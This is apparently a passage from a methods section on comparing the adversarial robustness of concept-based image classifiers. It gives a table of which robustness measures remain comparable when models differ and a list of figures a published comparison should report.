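If two models share a vocabulary and a score scale, all the measures below can compare them on the same images with the same budget. The table shows which comparisons remain possible when the models differ more.

| Measure | Different vocabularies | No concept layer | Match or report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | Yes | Yes | Classes, clean accuracy |
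| Prediction flip rate | Yes | Yes | Clean accuracy, and new labels if the picture may have changed |
| Share of images with any flip | Only on subsets of equal size | No | Threshold |
| Flip rate per concept | If a similar share is active | No | Threshold, number of active concepts |
| Jaccard similarity | After correction for chance | No | Threshold, similarity between clean images |
| Concept accuracy under attack | Relative to a constant answer | No | Clean concept accuracy, quality of the labels |
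| Distance between concept scores | No | No | Scale and spread of the scores |
| Rank correlation of concepts | With caution | No | Effect of a harmless edit |
| Distance to a class boundary in concept space | No | No | Standard deviation of each concept |
| Smallest image change that alters the class | Yes | Yes | Norm, pixel scale, attack effort |
| Certified radius for the class | Yes | Yes | Noise level, sample count, number of classes |
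| Class changes after imposed flips | With the same generator | With the same generator | Number and share of concepts flipped |

A published comparison should contain at least these figures for each model:

- The training method, the vocabulary size, the threshold, and the average number of active concepts on clean images.
- The number of images attacked, the rule for choosing them, and how many the rule removed.
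- Clean class accuracy and clean concept error, with the error of the best constant answer.
- The goal of each attack, its norm, its budget on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, and the numbers of steps and restarts, with success rates for at least three budgets.
- Accuracy under an attack on the class.
- The average numbers of concepts that an attack on the concepts removes and adds, with the average number of differences between two clean images.
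- The share of images on which both the class and the concepts survive every attack.
- The average paired difference from each rival model, with a confidence interval, and the number of training runs behind it.
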